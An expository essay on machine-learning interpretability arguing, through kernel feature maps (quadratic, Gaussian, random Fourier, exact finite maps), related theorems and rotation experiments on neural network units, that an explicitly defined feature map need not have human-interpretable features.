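# Why an explicit feature map need not be a human-interpretable one

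## What "explicit" and "interpretable" mean for a feature map

In machine learning, a feature map is a function that turns an input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers called features. The input may be a photograph, a patient's record or a pair of measurements. Nearly every learning method relies on such a map because predictions are calculated from numbers. Sometimes an engineer writes the map by hand, while a neural network learns it during training.

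A feature map is explicit when a stated rule gives the value of every feature on every input. A feature is interpretable, or nameable, when it has a short description that lets a given reader predict its value on new inputs. An explicit feature map need not have interpretable features, even though a person who has the formulas can compute every value. The reasons differ between kernel methods, linear algebra and trained neural networks.

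### A map with three features

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), it is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. A kernel is a function of two inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors. People generally treat its value as a measure of how similar the two inputs are.

*Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) explains that a method that needs only kernel values never has to compute the feature vectors. According to *Notes on Kernel Methods* (Pérez-Rosero, Salazar-Dubois and colleagues, 2025), a kernel k must be symmetric, and for any inputs x₁, …, x_N and any real numbers c₁, …, c_N, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs must never be negative. Any function that meets both conditions has a feature map, but they do not give a formula for the map's coordinates, and in practice people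 often never write one down.

For the quadratic kernel, K(x, y) = (x·y)², writing one down takes a line of school algebra. With two variables,

(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂².

The right-hand side is the inner product of (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) with (y₁², √2·y₁y₂, y₂²), so the feature map sends x to (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). The √2 is there because the cross term appears twice. For the two vectors above, the kernel gives 5² = 25 directly. The feature map sends x to (1, 2√2, 4) and y to (9, 3√2, 1), and their inner product is also 9 + 12 + 4 = 25.

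Let x₁ be the width of a rectangular window in metres and x₂ its height. The middle feature is then the window's area times about 1.41, and the outer two are the areas of squares built on its sides. Anyone who can picture the window can estimate all three, so this map is both explicit and interpretable.

Even here, different feature maps can give the same kernel. The Princeton lecture notes *kernel trick* use all the pairwise products instead: x₁x₁, x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂x₂. This map turns x into (1, 2, 2, 4) and y into (9, 3, 3, 1), and their inner product is again 9 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 25. The coordinates are still easy to interpret, since the only change is that one product is listed twice. Other changes of axes also preserve every inner product but produce coordinates with no recognizable meaning.

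*Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) describes the feature space of a polynomial kernel as finite and well understood, since it consists of products of the inputs up to some degree. Each product is easy to name, but their number grows quickly with the degree. With 100 inputs, the quadratic kernel has 5,050 distinct products, and the fifth power of the inner product has 91,962,520. The Gaussian kernel, another standard choice, needs infinitely many features.

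### A property of the rule and a relation to a reader

A feature map's explicitness depends only on its rule, but its interpretability also depends on the reader. The feature √2·x₁x₂ has a value for every input, no matter who is looking at it. If the window data had no labels and a reader saw only two columns, x₁ and x₂, the map would be just as explicit. The reader could still calculate every feature, but could no longer look at a window and guess what the numbers would be.

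The example also shows that a feature can be both explicit and interpretable when its rule is short and uses named quantities, because the rule can then serve as its own description. If the rule is several pages long, or the quantities have no names, a reader may be able to compute the feature but not describe what it represents.

In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) collected examples of both kinds of mismatch from projects with social workers, doctors, course instructors, security analysts and satellite operators. The rule for computing log(humidity) can be stated completely in plain words, but they say users may not be able to reason about the feature. An instructor knows roughly what "test grade over time", a feature from online courses, is about, but nobody can recompute it from the name because it could be the slope of a trend line or the gap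 between the latest grade and the average.

Zytek and colleagues' best evidence comes from child-welfare screening, where a linear model used over 400 features of a family's history to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. People had made every feature by hand and worded it in ordinary language, which much of the literature calls "interpretable". Even so, most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the style of explanation. They were confused by phrasings such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One expert saw that missing birth dates for both parents lowered the risk score, "which I can't imagine is protective". The researchers conclude that human wording is an incomplete definition of interpretability. They separate features that are readable (no unknown codes), human-worded (in the user's natural phrasing), understandable (about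 something the user can reason about) and meaningful (plausibly connected to the outcome).

This evidence comes from field experience with particular teams, mostly on tabular data or time series turned into tables, so it shows that plain wording can fail but not how often. It also conflates difficulty predicting a feature's value with difficulty understanding its effect on the score. The expert who balked at the birth dates could have predicted that feature's value but was puzzled by its effect. Still, the gap this evidence points to is real. In the same paper's review of 106 publications that mention interpretable features, only 30 offered any definition or measure, and one measured interpretability by asking users.

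In that one exception, Yadav and colleagues gave 35 online workers the definition and formula of each feature and asked them to calculate its value on new data. This tests whether a person can carry out a rule, and someone could pass but still be unable to guess the value without calculating it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey on whole formulas, with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how it behaves as one variable moves through an interval. Every formula in such a test is fully explicit, but the share of right answers depends on the people answering as well as on the formulas.

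### Description, number and combination

To follow a whole feature map, and not just one coordinate, a reader needs a short description of each feature that predicts its value, few enough features to keep track of, and a way to follow how the features combine into an output. Each of the 92 million products above has such a description, but there are far too many of them to keep track of.

Much of the later literature reuses the distinctions that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) drew for whole models. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution.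 Decomposability corresponds closely to the demand for descriptions, and simulatability to the demand for a manageable number of features and steps.

Linear models are about as explicit as models get, but Lipton argued that they lose simulatability when they have very many features and decomposability when their features are heavily engineered. He thought a large enough linear model, rule list or decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

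Even when a model's features are few and have plain names, a reader who understands each one can still draw the wrong conclusion from its weight. Lipton gives the example of a model of flu risk in which vaccination is one input. Its weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

*Interpretability in ML*, an Alignment Forum post, gives a starker example: a decision tree only three levels deep, trained on images of digits with the 784 raw brightness values as features. The tree has at most seven tests, so anyone can run it by hand, and it classified half of the images correctly. Each feature can be described briefly and exactly as the brightness of one pixel, yet the author found it "not clear at all" why the splits fell on those pixels. A reader can work through every step of this model and still learn almost nothing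 about how a 4 differs from a 7.

### How the two properties come to be confused

Part of the trouble is that Lipton's third term, algorithmic transparency, has shifted from meaning what one can prove about training to meaning explicitness, while keeping the word "transparency". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats Lipton's three notions as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, which makes algorithmic transparency the weakest grade. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to how a model generates its output, and generally requires only that the user can inspect the model through mathematical analysis. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which follows Lipton's scheme, the term means that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open.

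*Explainable AI* (2021) lists support vector machines, the best-known kernel method, among "transparent" methods that satisfy all three of Lipton's notions, though the same passage includes the caveat that complex input features are not readily interpretable. The label may be fair for a linear support vector machine that uses a handful of named measurements, but it is hard to see what decomposability, one of Lipton's notions, could mean for one that uses infinitely many kernel features.

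The word "feature" adds to the confusion because it means different things in two fields. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025), a theory of how two-layer networks learn, describes both meanings in an appendix. In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, a feature is a component of the network that corresponds to a concept or function a human can interpret. The paper notes that such definitions generally lack precise mathematics. In deep learning theory, features come from the neural tangent kernel, whose feature map lists the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight, or how fast the output changes as that weight alone changes slightly. A network with a million weights therefore has a million features for each output. The paper calls this definition mathematically precise but says it "offers limited interpretability".

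So a theorist can prove that a network "learns features", and an interpretability researcher can take this to mean that it learns concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considers defining a feature as any function of the input, but finds this too loose for interpretability because "cat" and "car" seem like features, while "cat + car" seems like a mixture of them. Yet a coordinate that adds the two is defined just as exactly as a coordinate for either one alone.

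To keep the senses of "feature" apart, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, the internal component that carries information, from the content, what the information is about. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes the content in its definition of a feature as a structure in the network's activations that predicts a given concept and is causally relevant to it. Under that definition, "uninterpretable feature" is nearly a contradiction, though the phrase makes sense in learning theory. Usage varies even within interpretability research, where *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds "feature" applied to single neurons, directions in activation space and nodes in circuits. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) warns that even a feature with a descriptive label may match no concept people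 use, and that the label may miss what the feature does in the computation.

### The claim and the best case against it

The claim to test is that a feature map can be completely explicit even if a competent reader has no usable descriptions of its features, has too many features to consider, or cannot follow how they combine. The quadratic kernel on window sizes has a feature map that is both explicit and interpretable, but it is not a counterexample, because the claim is only that explicitness does not guarantee interpretability.

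The opposing view holds that anything explicit can in principle be analysed, so reading an explicit map mostly takes patience. The 2020 definition, on which openness to mathematical analysis is enough for algorithmic transparency, comes close to this view. The view has considerable merit, because an explicit map supports proofs that don't require naming its features. *Interpolation with the polynomial kernels* (2022) uses the finite feature map of a polynomial kernel to show that the table of kernel values between distinct points can be singular, meaning that it has no inverse. For example, the quadratic kernel in two variables has three features, so among any four inputs at least one feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, and there is some set of four target values that no weighted sum of the features can match.

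Mathematical analysis sometimes produces a feature map that is both explicit and interpretable. Kunin and colleagues studied a network that adds whole numbers the way a clock adds hours, starting over at some number p. They proved that a neuron starting from very small weights aligns with a cosine wave at the strongest frequency in the vectors that encode the numbers. Further groups of neurons then align with the weaker frequencies in order. In a run with p = 20 and an encoding built from three waves, the 18 neurons separated into groups by frequency, as the theory predicts. Anyone who remembers trigonometry can read the resulting formula. However, the task has a symmetry that most tasks lack, and the theory covers only two-layer networks.

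The two sides disagree about how far an explicit feature map is interpretable "in principle". *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* concedes that a person could not work out a model's decision by thought alone if the model had a very large number of simple rules. If size is the only obstacle, the opposing view survives, since better tools and more time will reduce that obstacle. The view is much harder to defend if some explicit features have no short description, or if the same function has many equally explicit sets of coordinates and the rule doesn't specify which set to read.

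## The Gaussian kernel written out feature by feature

The Gaussian kernel gives two inputs the similarity

K(x, y) = exp(−γ|x − y|²).

Here |x − y|² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and y, and the positive number γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical inputs have similarity 1, and distant ones have similarity close to 0. The kernel has infinitely many features, but deriving them takes only school algebra and one power series, so it is a fair test of whether interpreting an explicit map mostly takes patience.

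### Deriving the features

Suppose first that each input is a single number. Multiplying out the square gives −γ(x − y)² = −γx² − γy² + 2γxy, so the kernel splits into three factors:

exp(−γ(x − y)²) = exp(−γx²) · exp(−γy²) · exp(2γxy).

The first two factors involve one input each. Only the third ties x to y, and the series eᵗ = 1 + t + t²/2! + t³/3! + … turns it into a sum:

exp(2γxy) = 1 + (2γ)xy + (2γ)²x²y²/2! + (2γ)³x³y³/3! + …

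Every term is a power of x times the same power of y, times a constant. Splitting each constant evenly between the two inputs gives the features

φₖ(x) = √((2γ)ᵏ/k!) · xᵏ · exp(−γx²), for k = 0, 1, 2, and so on.

Feature k is therefore the kth power of the input, rescaled and multiplied by a damping factor, exp(−γx²), which is close to 1 for small inputs and close to 0 for large ones. Gheondea (2025), in *An Operator Theoretical Approach to Mercer's Theorem*, derives the map using the same split and proves that the features form an orthonormal basis of the kernel's function space. That space contains every weighted sum of the features whose squared weights have a finite total.

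For example, with γ = 1/2, x = 1 and y = 0.5, computing the kernel directly gives exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.8825. The first four features of 1 are about 0.607, 0.607, 0.429 and 0.248, and those of 0.5 are about 0.882, 0.441, 0.156 and 0.045. Multiplying corresponding features and adding the products gives running totals of about 0.535, 0.803, 0.870 and 0.881. A fifth feature brings the total to 0.882.

When each input is a list of d numbers, the inner product x·y replaces xy. Its kth power multiplies out into products of k entries, just as (x·y)² did for the windows, and each distinct product becomes a feature. If α₁, …, α_d are the exponents and k is their sum, the feature is

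φ(x) = √((2γ)ᵏ/(α₁!⋯α_d!)) · x₁^α₁ ⋯ x_d^α_d · exp(−γ|x|²).

For a window of width x₁ and height x₂, with γ = 1/2, the list of features starts with 1, x₁, x₂, x₁²/√2, x₁x₂ and x₂²/√2, each multiplied by the same damping factor. The last three are the quadratic kernel's features multiplied by that factor and a constant. The list is infinite, but we can compute any entry.

### What a product of pixels would have to mean

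Suppose the inputs are images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Gheondea gives a formula for the number of distinct products of a given degree. Summing it from degree 0 upwards gives 308,505 features of degree at most 2 and 80,931,145 of degree at most 3. Naming the features of degree at most 3 at one per second would take about two and a half years without a break, and degree 7 alone adds some 37 quadrillion features.

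A seventh-degree feature can be the product of the brightness values of seven different pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the ink is bright, this product is close to zero unless all seven pixels are inked, and the damping factor shrinks it further when the picture contains a lot of ink. A reader could describe the feature as "these seven pixels are all inked, and there isn't much ink overall".

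This description is short, but it seldom works as a name for anything in the handwriting. Since most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, someone with the seven positions marked on the page could often guess whether the value is close to zero. The guess is harder with greyer images because errors multiply: seven pixels at 0.9 give a product of 0.48, while seven at 0.8 give 0.21. If the seven pixels happened to lie along the top bar of a 7, the feature would roughly mean "has a top bar here", and a reader could predict it without checking each pixel. But nearly all the products combine scattered pixels, many of them with one pixel repeated several times, and correspond to no part of a digit. The reader can still calculate these features, but their descriptions only tell the reader which pixels to multiply.

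The damped products are not especially hard to understand individually, which partly supports the view that explicitness is nearly enough. But there are far too many of them, and the kernel does not require these features.

### Other features for the same kernel

The expansion measured inputs from zero, but the distance between x and y stays the same if one subtracts any fixed point c from both. Minh (2012), in *Further Properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, uses this to produce a separate orthonormal basis for every choice of c. Its features are the same damped products with x − c in place of x:

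φₖ(x) = √((2γ)ᵏ/k!) · (x − c)ᵏ · exp(−γ(x − c)²)

in one dimension, and likewise in d. Since c can be any point, there are uncountably many of these bases, and all of them give the same kernel and the same function space.

The feature values can change a lot with c. With c = 1, the input 1 has first feature 1 and all others 0, because x − c is zero. The input 0.5 has the features 0.882, −0.441, 0.156, −0.045, and so on. The first feature alone gives their inner product, 0.8825, whereas the basis centred on zero needed about five features to come close. For digits, c could be a blank page, a uniform grey or a particular person's 7, and each choice gives a complete set of features.

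Minh's family is only a small part of the possible feature maps for the Gaussian kernel. Gheondea proves that any orthonormal basis of the function space rebuilds the kernel, and that any two feature maps without unnecessary dimensions differ by a transformation that preserves lengths and inner products.

Karvonen, Oates and Girolami (2021), in *Integration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian kernels*, compare the damped powers with a common alternative, the Mercer basis. To construct it, one first assumes a distribution for the inputs, such as a bell curve around zero with a chosen spread. One then chooses features so that the product of any two different features averages zero under this distribution. For the Gaussian kernel, the resulting features are damped Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, x, x² − 1 and x³ − 3x, where x is the rescaled input. Both the rescaling and the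 damping depend on the assumed spread, so two people who use the same kernel but assume different spreads get different Mercer features.

The Mercer basis has a practical advantage because its feature weights shrink exponentially and one can see what a truncation would lose on typical inputs. Karvonen and colleagues still think the damped powers are preferable in many situations. They were working on numerical integration, and their error analysis did not need the averaging property. That is a good reason to choose a basis, but it is unrelated to whether anyone can interpret the features.

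### Two ways to a finite map

The difficulty goes beyond the infinite number of features, which can be avoided in two ways. One is approximate but works for any inputs, and the other is exact but depends on the training data.

Random Fourier features take the approximate route. Ghiasi-Shirazi and Qaraei (2024), in *An Exact Finite-dimensional Explicit Feature Map for Kernel Functions*, describe them as a way to approximate a kernel that depends only on x − y by sampling from its Fourier transform. For the Gaussian kernel, this means drawing a vector w whose entries are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 2γ. The average of cos(w·(x − y)) over all such draws is exactly exp(−γ|x − y|²), and

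cos(w·(x − y)) = cos(w·x)cos(w·y) + sin(w·x)sin(w·y),

so each draw supplies two features, cos(w·x) and sin(w·x). With D draws, one divides every feature by √D. For x = 1, y = 0.5 and γ = 1/2, the typical error is about 0.016 with 100 draws and 0.0016 with 10,000.

On MNIST, each of these features is a sinusoidal function of a random weighted sum of all 784 pixels. Once the weights are saved, the rule is completely explicit, but a name for the feature would have to describe 784 random numbers. Running the random number generator again produces different weights that work equally well.

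Ghiasi-Shirazi and Qaraei's own map takes the exact route. Given N training inputs, let K be the N × N matrix of their similarities to one another, and let k(z) be the list of similarities between a new input z and each training input. They define

φ(z) = K^(−1/2) k(z),

where K^(−1/2) is the matrix that undoes K when applied twice. The proof takes two steps. For a training input xₙ, the inner product φ(xₙ)·φ(z) equals k(xₙ)ᵀK⁻¹k(z). But k(xₙ) is the nth row of K, so multiplying it by K⁻¹ leaves a 1 in position n and zeros elsewhere, which picks out the similarity between xₙ and z.

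The map reproduces the kernel exactly whenever at least one of the two inputs comes from the training set. Ghiasi-Shirazi and Qaraei argue that this suffices, because learning algorithms compare training inputs with one another or with new inputs. When both inputs are new, the map's result can differ from the kernel's. If the training inputs are 1 and 0.5 and γ = 1/2, the map gives the new input 0 a similarity of 0.913 with itself, while the kernel gives 1.

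The same data allow other exact maps, since any factorization of K into a matrix times its own transpose gives one. A Cholesky factorization uses a triangular matrix, and an eigendecomposition uses the directions in which the data vary most and least in the feature space. The table below gives the features of the same two inputs, 1 and 0.5, in five of the maps. The inner product is 0.8825 in every row.

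| Map | Features of 1 | Features of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Damped powers, c = 0 | 0.607, 0.607, 0.429, 0.248, … | 0.882, 0.441, 0.156, 0.045, … |
| Damped powers, c = 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0.882, −0.441, 0.156, −0.045, … |
| Square root of K | 0.857, 0.515 | 0.515, 0.857 |
| Cholesky | 1, 0 | 0.882, 0.470 |
| Eigendecomposition | 0.970, 0.242 | 0.970, −0.242 |

In the Cholesky version, the first training input always gets the features 1, 0, 0, and so on, so shuffling the data file changes the coordinates.

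The exact map is built from similarities that a person can interpret. Each entry of k(z) is the similarity of z to one training example, and a person can look at training image 17 and guess roughly how similar a new image is to it. Multiplying by K^(−1/2) mixes these similarities so that the ordinary inner product gives the correct kernel value. One could instead use k(z) as the feature vector and put K⁻¹ into the inner product. The features would then be easier to name, but the inner product would be harder to interpret, because K⁻¹ combines every similarity with every other.

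Ghiasi-Shirazi and Qaraei applied two ninth-degree polynomial kernels to 500 training images each of the digits 2, 4 and 7. Written out in products of pixels, either kernel has over 3 × 10²⁰ features, whereas their map has 1,500. They passed the mapped data to t-SNE, a program that draws high-dimensional points on a plane so that near neighbours stay together. The digits separated much better under the kernel that first rescaled brightness to between −1 and 1. This helped people understand something about the kernels without having to read any of the 1,500 coordinates, because t-SNE works from distances between points, which one can calculate from kernel values alone.

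### No exact map keeps the input variables apart

All the multivariable maps so far mix the input variables. Even the simplest damped product, the constant 1 times exp(−γ|x|²), depends on every variable through |x|². In *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees*, Fleissner, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar (2024) call a feature map interpretable if each coordinate depends on exactly one input variable. They proved that for the Gaussian kernel in two or more dimensions, some datasets have no such map, however many coordinates are allowed and even if the map can depend on the data.

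Three points are enough: p = (0, 0), q = (1, 0) and r = (1, 1). Suppose an interpretable map exists. Collect the coordinates that depend on x₁ into one block and those that depend on x₂ into another. Moving from p to q changes only x₁, and moving from q to r changes only x₂, so the three feature vectors must have the form

φ(p) = (a, b), φ(q) = (c, b), φ(r) = (c, d),

where a, b, c and d are themselves vectors. The three similarities are then

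K(p, q) = a·c + b·b,
K(q, r) = c·c + b·d,
K(p, r) = a·c + b·d.

Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves b·b + c·c, the similarity of q with itself, which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. Therefore K(p, r) = K(p, q) + K(q, r) − 1.

Now put in the actual values. The points p and q are at squared distance 1, as are q and r, while p and r are at squared distance 2. The equation becomes

e^(−2γ) = 2e^(−γ) − 1, or (1 − e^(−γ))² = 0,

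which holds only if γ = 0. Every Gaussian kernel has γ above 0, so no such map exists. Fleissner and colleagues' own proof derives a negative similarity for large γ, which is impossible, and then rescales the points to cover other values.

The argument also works for any rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. If the sides have lengths s and t, the final equation becomes (1 − exp(−γs²))(1 − exp(−γt²)) = 0, which is also impossible. Any dataset that contains three corners of such a rectangle therefore rules out a map of this kind.

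When the inputs can vary continuously, a stronger conclusion follows from Minh's proof that the Gaussian kernel's function space contains no constant function except zero. A coordinate that ignored x₂ would be constant along any line on which only x₂ changes. On that line the kernel is the one-dimensional Gaussian kernel and the coordinate is one of its features, so the coordinate belongs to that kernel's function space and must be zero along the line. Therefore, in any exact map on all images with brightness between 0 and 1, every coordinate that isn't zero everywhere depends on all 784 pixels.

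### Features that rise and then fall

Fleissner and colleagues' second theorem concerns a single input variable, where mixing cannot occur. They showed that for some datasets, every feature map of the one-dimensional Gaussian kernel has at least one coordinate that is not monotonic, meaning that it rises in some places and falls in others as the input increases.

Take three inputs in increasing order, x, y and z. Let u be the change in the feature vector from x to y, and v the change from y to z. If every coordinate were monotonic, the matching entries of u and v would never have opposite signs, so u·v could not be negative. Since all the feature vectors have length 1, their inner products fix the lengths of u, v and u + v, and a short calculation gives

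u·v = K(x, y) + K(y, z) − K(x, z) − 1.

If the points are far enough apart, all three similarities are close to 0 and the right-hand side is close to −1. With γ = 1/2 and the inputs 0, 2 and 4, it is about −0.73. At least one coordinate must therefore rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Closely spaced points need not give a contradiction, which is why the theorem guarantees only that a suitable dataset exists.

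For positive x, the damped power xᵏ exp(−γx²) rises until x = √(k/(2γ)) and then falls. With γ = 1/2, the seventh feature (k = 7) peaks at about x = 2.65.

### What the theorems leave open

Fleissner and colleagues use dependence on a single variable as a stand-in for interpretability because they wanted to approximate kernel clustering, which groups data by distance in the feature space, with a decision tree that tests one input at each branch. A cut on a feature translates into such a test only if the feature depends on one variable. If the feature is also monotonic, the test is simply whether the input is above some threshold. The definition and proofs are sufficient for that purpose, but they do not show that people cannot read the features.

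The window's area, x₁x₂, is easy to understand but depends on two variables. Like the Gaussian kernel, the quadratic kernel has no interpretable feature map in Fleissner and colleagues' sense, even though its three features are easy to name. At the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), its feature vectors must have squared lengths 0, 1, 1 and 4. If every coordinate depended on only one variable, as the definition requires, the squared length would be a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, and the last value would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, not 4.

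The stronger conclusion from Minh's result has the same weakness. The average brightness of an image depends on all 784 pixels, yet it is one of the image's easiest properties to name. People also often use features that rise and then fall, such as "a normal body temperature". Fleissner and colleagues effectively concede this by widening their definition of an interpretable tree to let a branch test whether an input lies inside an interval.

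A map can also pass the test without being readable. The definition applies to maps on a given dataset, so a coordinate counts as a function of x₁ if knowing x₁ determines its value on that dataset. If x₁ is a precise measurement that differs in every case, any coordinate qualifies, because a table can list its value for each x₁. The square root, Cholesky and eigendecomposition maps would all count as interpretable on such data. The theorem's title, "The Gaussian kernel cannot have interpretable feature maps", therefore overstates the result. The proof shows only that no map handles the variables separately on every dataset.

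### How much size, mixing and non-uniqueness each matter

Infinite size sounds like the decisive obstacle, but most of an infinite list can be negligible. Since K(x, x) = 1, the squared features of any input add up to 1, and the expansion shows how much of this total each degree carries. The share of degree k is

exp(−m) · mᵏ/k!, where m = 2γ|x|².

This is the Poisson distribution with mean m. For an image with 100 fully inked pixels and the rest blank, |x|² = 100. If γ = 0.01, the mean is 2, and degrees 0 to 3 account for 86% of the total. If γ = 0.05, the mean is 10, and the same degrees account for about 1%. Truncation can make the list finite, but even with γ = 0.01, reaching 86% takes 81 million products.

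The difficulty nearly disappears when γ is very small. Alvarez (2026) proved in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* that as γ approaches 0, the Gaussian feature vectors of any finite dataset come to have the same geometry as the raw inputs, apart from an overall scale. This happens because, in the expansion, the constant feature stays near 1 for every input, the first-degree features approach √(2γ) times the inputs, and all higher-degree features become negligible in comparison. The gap in the three-point proof, (1 − e^(−γ))², also shrinks, from 0.155 at γ = 1/2 to 0.0001 at γ = 0.01. A Gaussian map with small enough γ can therefore be about as readable as the inputs, but the kernel then does little that a linear method on those inputs would not do.

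Size also cannot be the whole explanation, because the last three maps in the table have two features each and reproduce the kernel exactly on the training inputs. With 1,500 images, such a map has 1,500 features, which is a lot to read but far fewer than 10²⁰, and the features are still blends of similarities that nobody has a word for. Size does prevent a reader from following the whole damped-product map, even if each product has an adequate description.

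A feature that mixes inputs can't be given the easiest kind of description, one that mentions a single input. For continuous inputs, this applies to every coordinate of every exact map. Whether a feature is still readable depends on how it mixes the inputs. People already have words for some mixtures, such as area and average brightness, but not for a random wave over 784 pixels. The theorems show that mixing must occur, but not whether the resulting features are readable.

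Non-uniqueness is a separate problem, because even a feature that is easy to name can reflect an arbitrary choice of basis. In Minh's basis centred on c, the first feature is exp(−γ|x − c|²), the similarity of x to c. If c is a picture of a 7, anyone can read this feature as "looks like that 7". But c can be any picture, including a photograph of a cat shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels, and the features are just as explicit and the kernel is the same. Someone who correctly identifies a feature as similarity to the cat learns only which centre was chosen.

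## Rotating the axes: same function, different coordinates

Minh changed the Gaussian kernel's features by moving their centre. Rotating the coordinate axes also changes the features, and this works for any map with at least two features, including small maps whose features anyone can interpret.

### Computing 25 from rotated features

To rotate a feature vector, one multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a square matrix whose transpose undoes it, so that QᵀQ is the identity. If Qφ(x) replaces φ(x) for every input, the inner products stay the same:

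Qφ(x) · Qφ(y) = φ(x)ᵀQᵀQφ(y) = φ(x) · φ(y).

The kernel is therefore the same, and so are all lengths, distances and angles between feature vectors, because they depend only on inner products.

The quadratic kernel's map sends a window of width x₁ and height x₂ to (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). Turning the first two axes by 45° and leaving the third alone gives the features

x₁²/√2 − x₁x₂, x₁²/√2 + x₁x₂, and x₂².

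For x = (1, 2) these are −1.293, 2.707 and 4. For y = (3, 1) they are 3.364, 9.364 and 1. Multiplying matching entries and adding gives −4.349 + 25.349 + 4 = 25, as before.

The third feature is still the area of a square built on the window's height. The second is about 0.71 times the square of the width plus the area of the window, a quantity with no common name. The first is positive when the width is more than 1.41 times the height and negative when it is less, so a reader might call it "how far the window lies on its side". That name fits the feature's sign but not its magnitude. A window 1 metre wide and 2 metres high gets −1.29, while a slit 10 centimetres wide and 5 metres high gets −0.49, even though it is far more upright.

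A model that uses the features can compensate exactly for the rotation by changing its weights. Suppose a linear model predicts the cost of the glass from the window's area alone. In the original coordinates, it puts a weight of 1/√2 on the middle feature and zero on the others. In the rotated coordinates, the weights −1/2, 1/2 and 0 give the same prediction. For the first window, they give (2.707 + 1.293)/2 = 2, which is its area. The squared weights add up to 1/2 in both cases, so methods that penalize that sum, such as ridge regression and support vector machines, apply the same penalty in either set of coordinates. But someone who reads the weights finds one relevant feature in the original coordinates and two in the rotated ones.

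The same compensation works inside a neural network. If the next layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WQᵀ cancels the rotation, since WQᵀQφ(x) = Wφ(x). The freedom to choose a rotation also grows with the number of features. Specifying a rotation in n dimensions takes n(n − 1)/2 angles, which is 3 for the quadratic map and 32,640 for a layer with 256 features.

### Single units and random mixtures

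Each layer of a trained network turns the input into a list of activations, one per unit (or neuron), and the weights give an explicit rule for computing each activation. If the next layer could use a rotated version of this list just as well, it isn't obvious that individual units are worth looking at.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random directions in a network trained on MNIST and in AlexNet, an image classifier. For each unit, they collected the held-out images that activated it most strongly. They did the same for random directions, each a random weighted sum of all the units. The top digits for one MNIST unit shared a lower round stroke, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. On AlexNet, too, both units and random directions produced sets of images that looked coherent.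 They concluded that the natural basis, the one given by the units, was no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning seemed to lie in the whole space of activations.

However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest responses. They acknowledged that this kind of analysis "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain". Looking at the top images is a weak test of whether someone can predict a feature's value, because pictures with activations similar to the top-scoring picture's will score nearly as high. The top images are therefore likely to look coherent for almost any direction.

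In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) devised a test that covers a whole dataset. They assembled images that people had labelled, either pixel by pixel or as a whole, with 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They tested units in convolutional layers, where each unit produces a coarse map of activations across the image. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image, marked the region above the threshold and compared it with the region labelled with each concept.

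The score is the area where the two regions overlap, divided by the area that at least one covers, with both areas totalled over the dataset. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low enough that if the unit and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight is enough. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The layer's overall score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

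Human raters also checked the automatic labels. They had found 194 of the 256 units interpretable in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels as good descriptions of the most strongly activating image patches, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

Bau and colleagues then rotated the 256 activations of this layer by a matrix Q drawn uniformly from all possible rotations. Each new coordinate was a mixture of all 256 units, with typical weights of about 1/16, positive or negative. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The network's classifications need not change, because the later part of the network can undo the rotation exactly by first multiplying by Qᵀ.

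They also applied partial rotations to see what happens in between. A rotation in 256 dimensions turns up to 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and a partial rotation turns every plane by the same fraction of its angle. The number of detectors declined as the fraction grew. If nameable concepts lay along most directions, a rotation would have replaced one set of detectors with another and left the count roughly unchanged.

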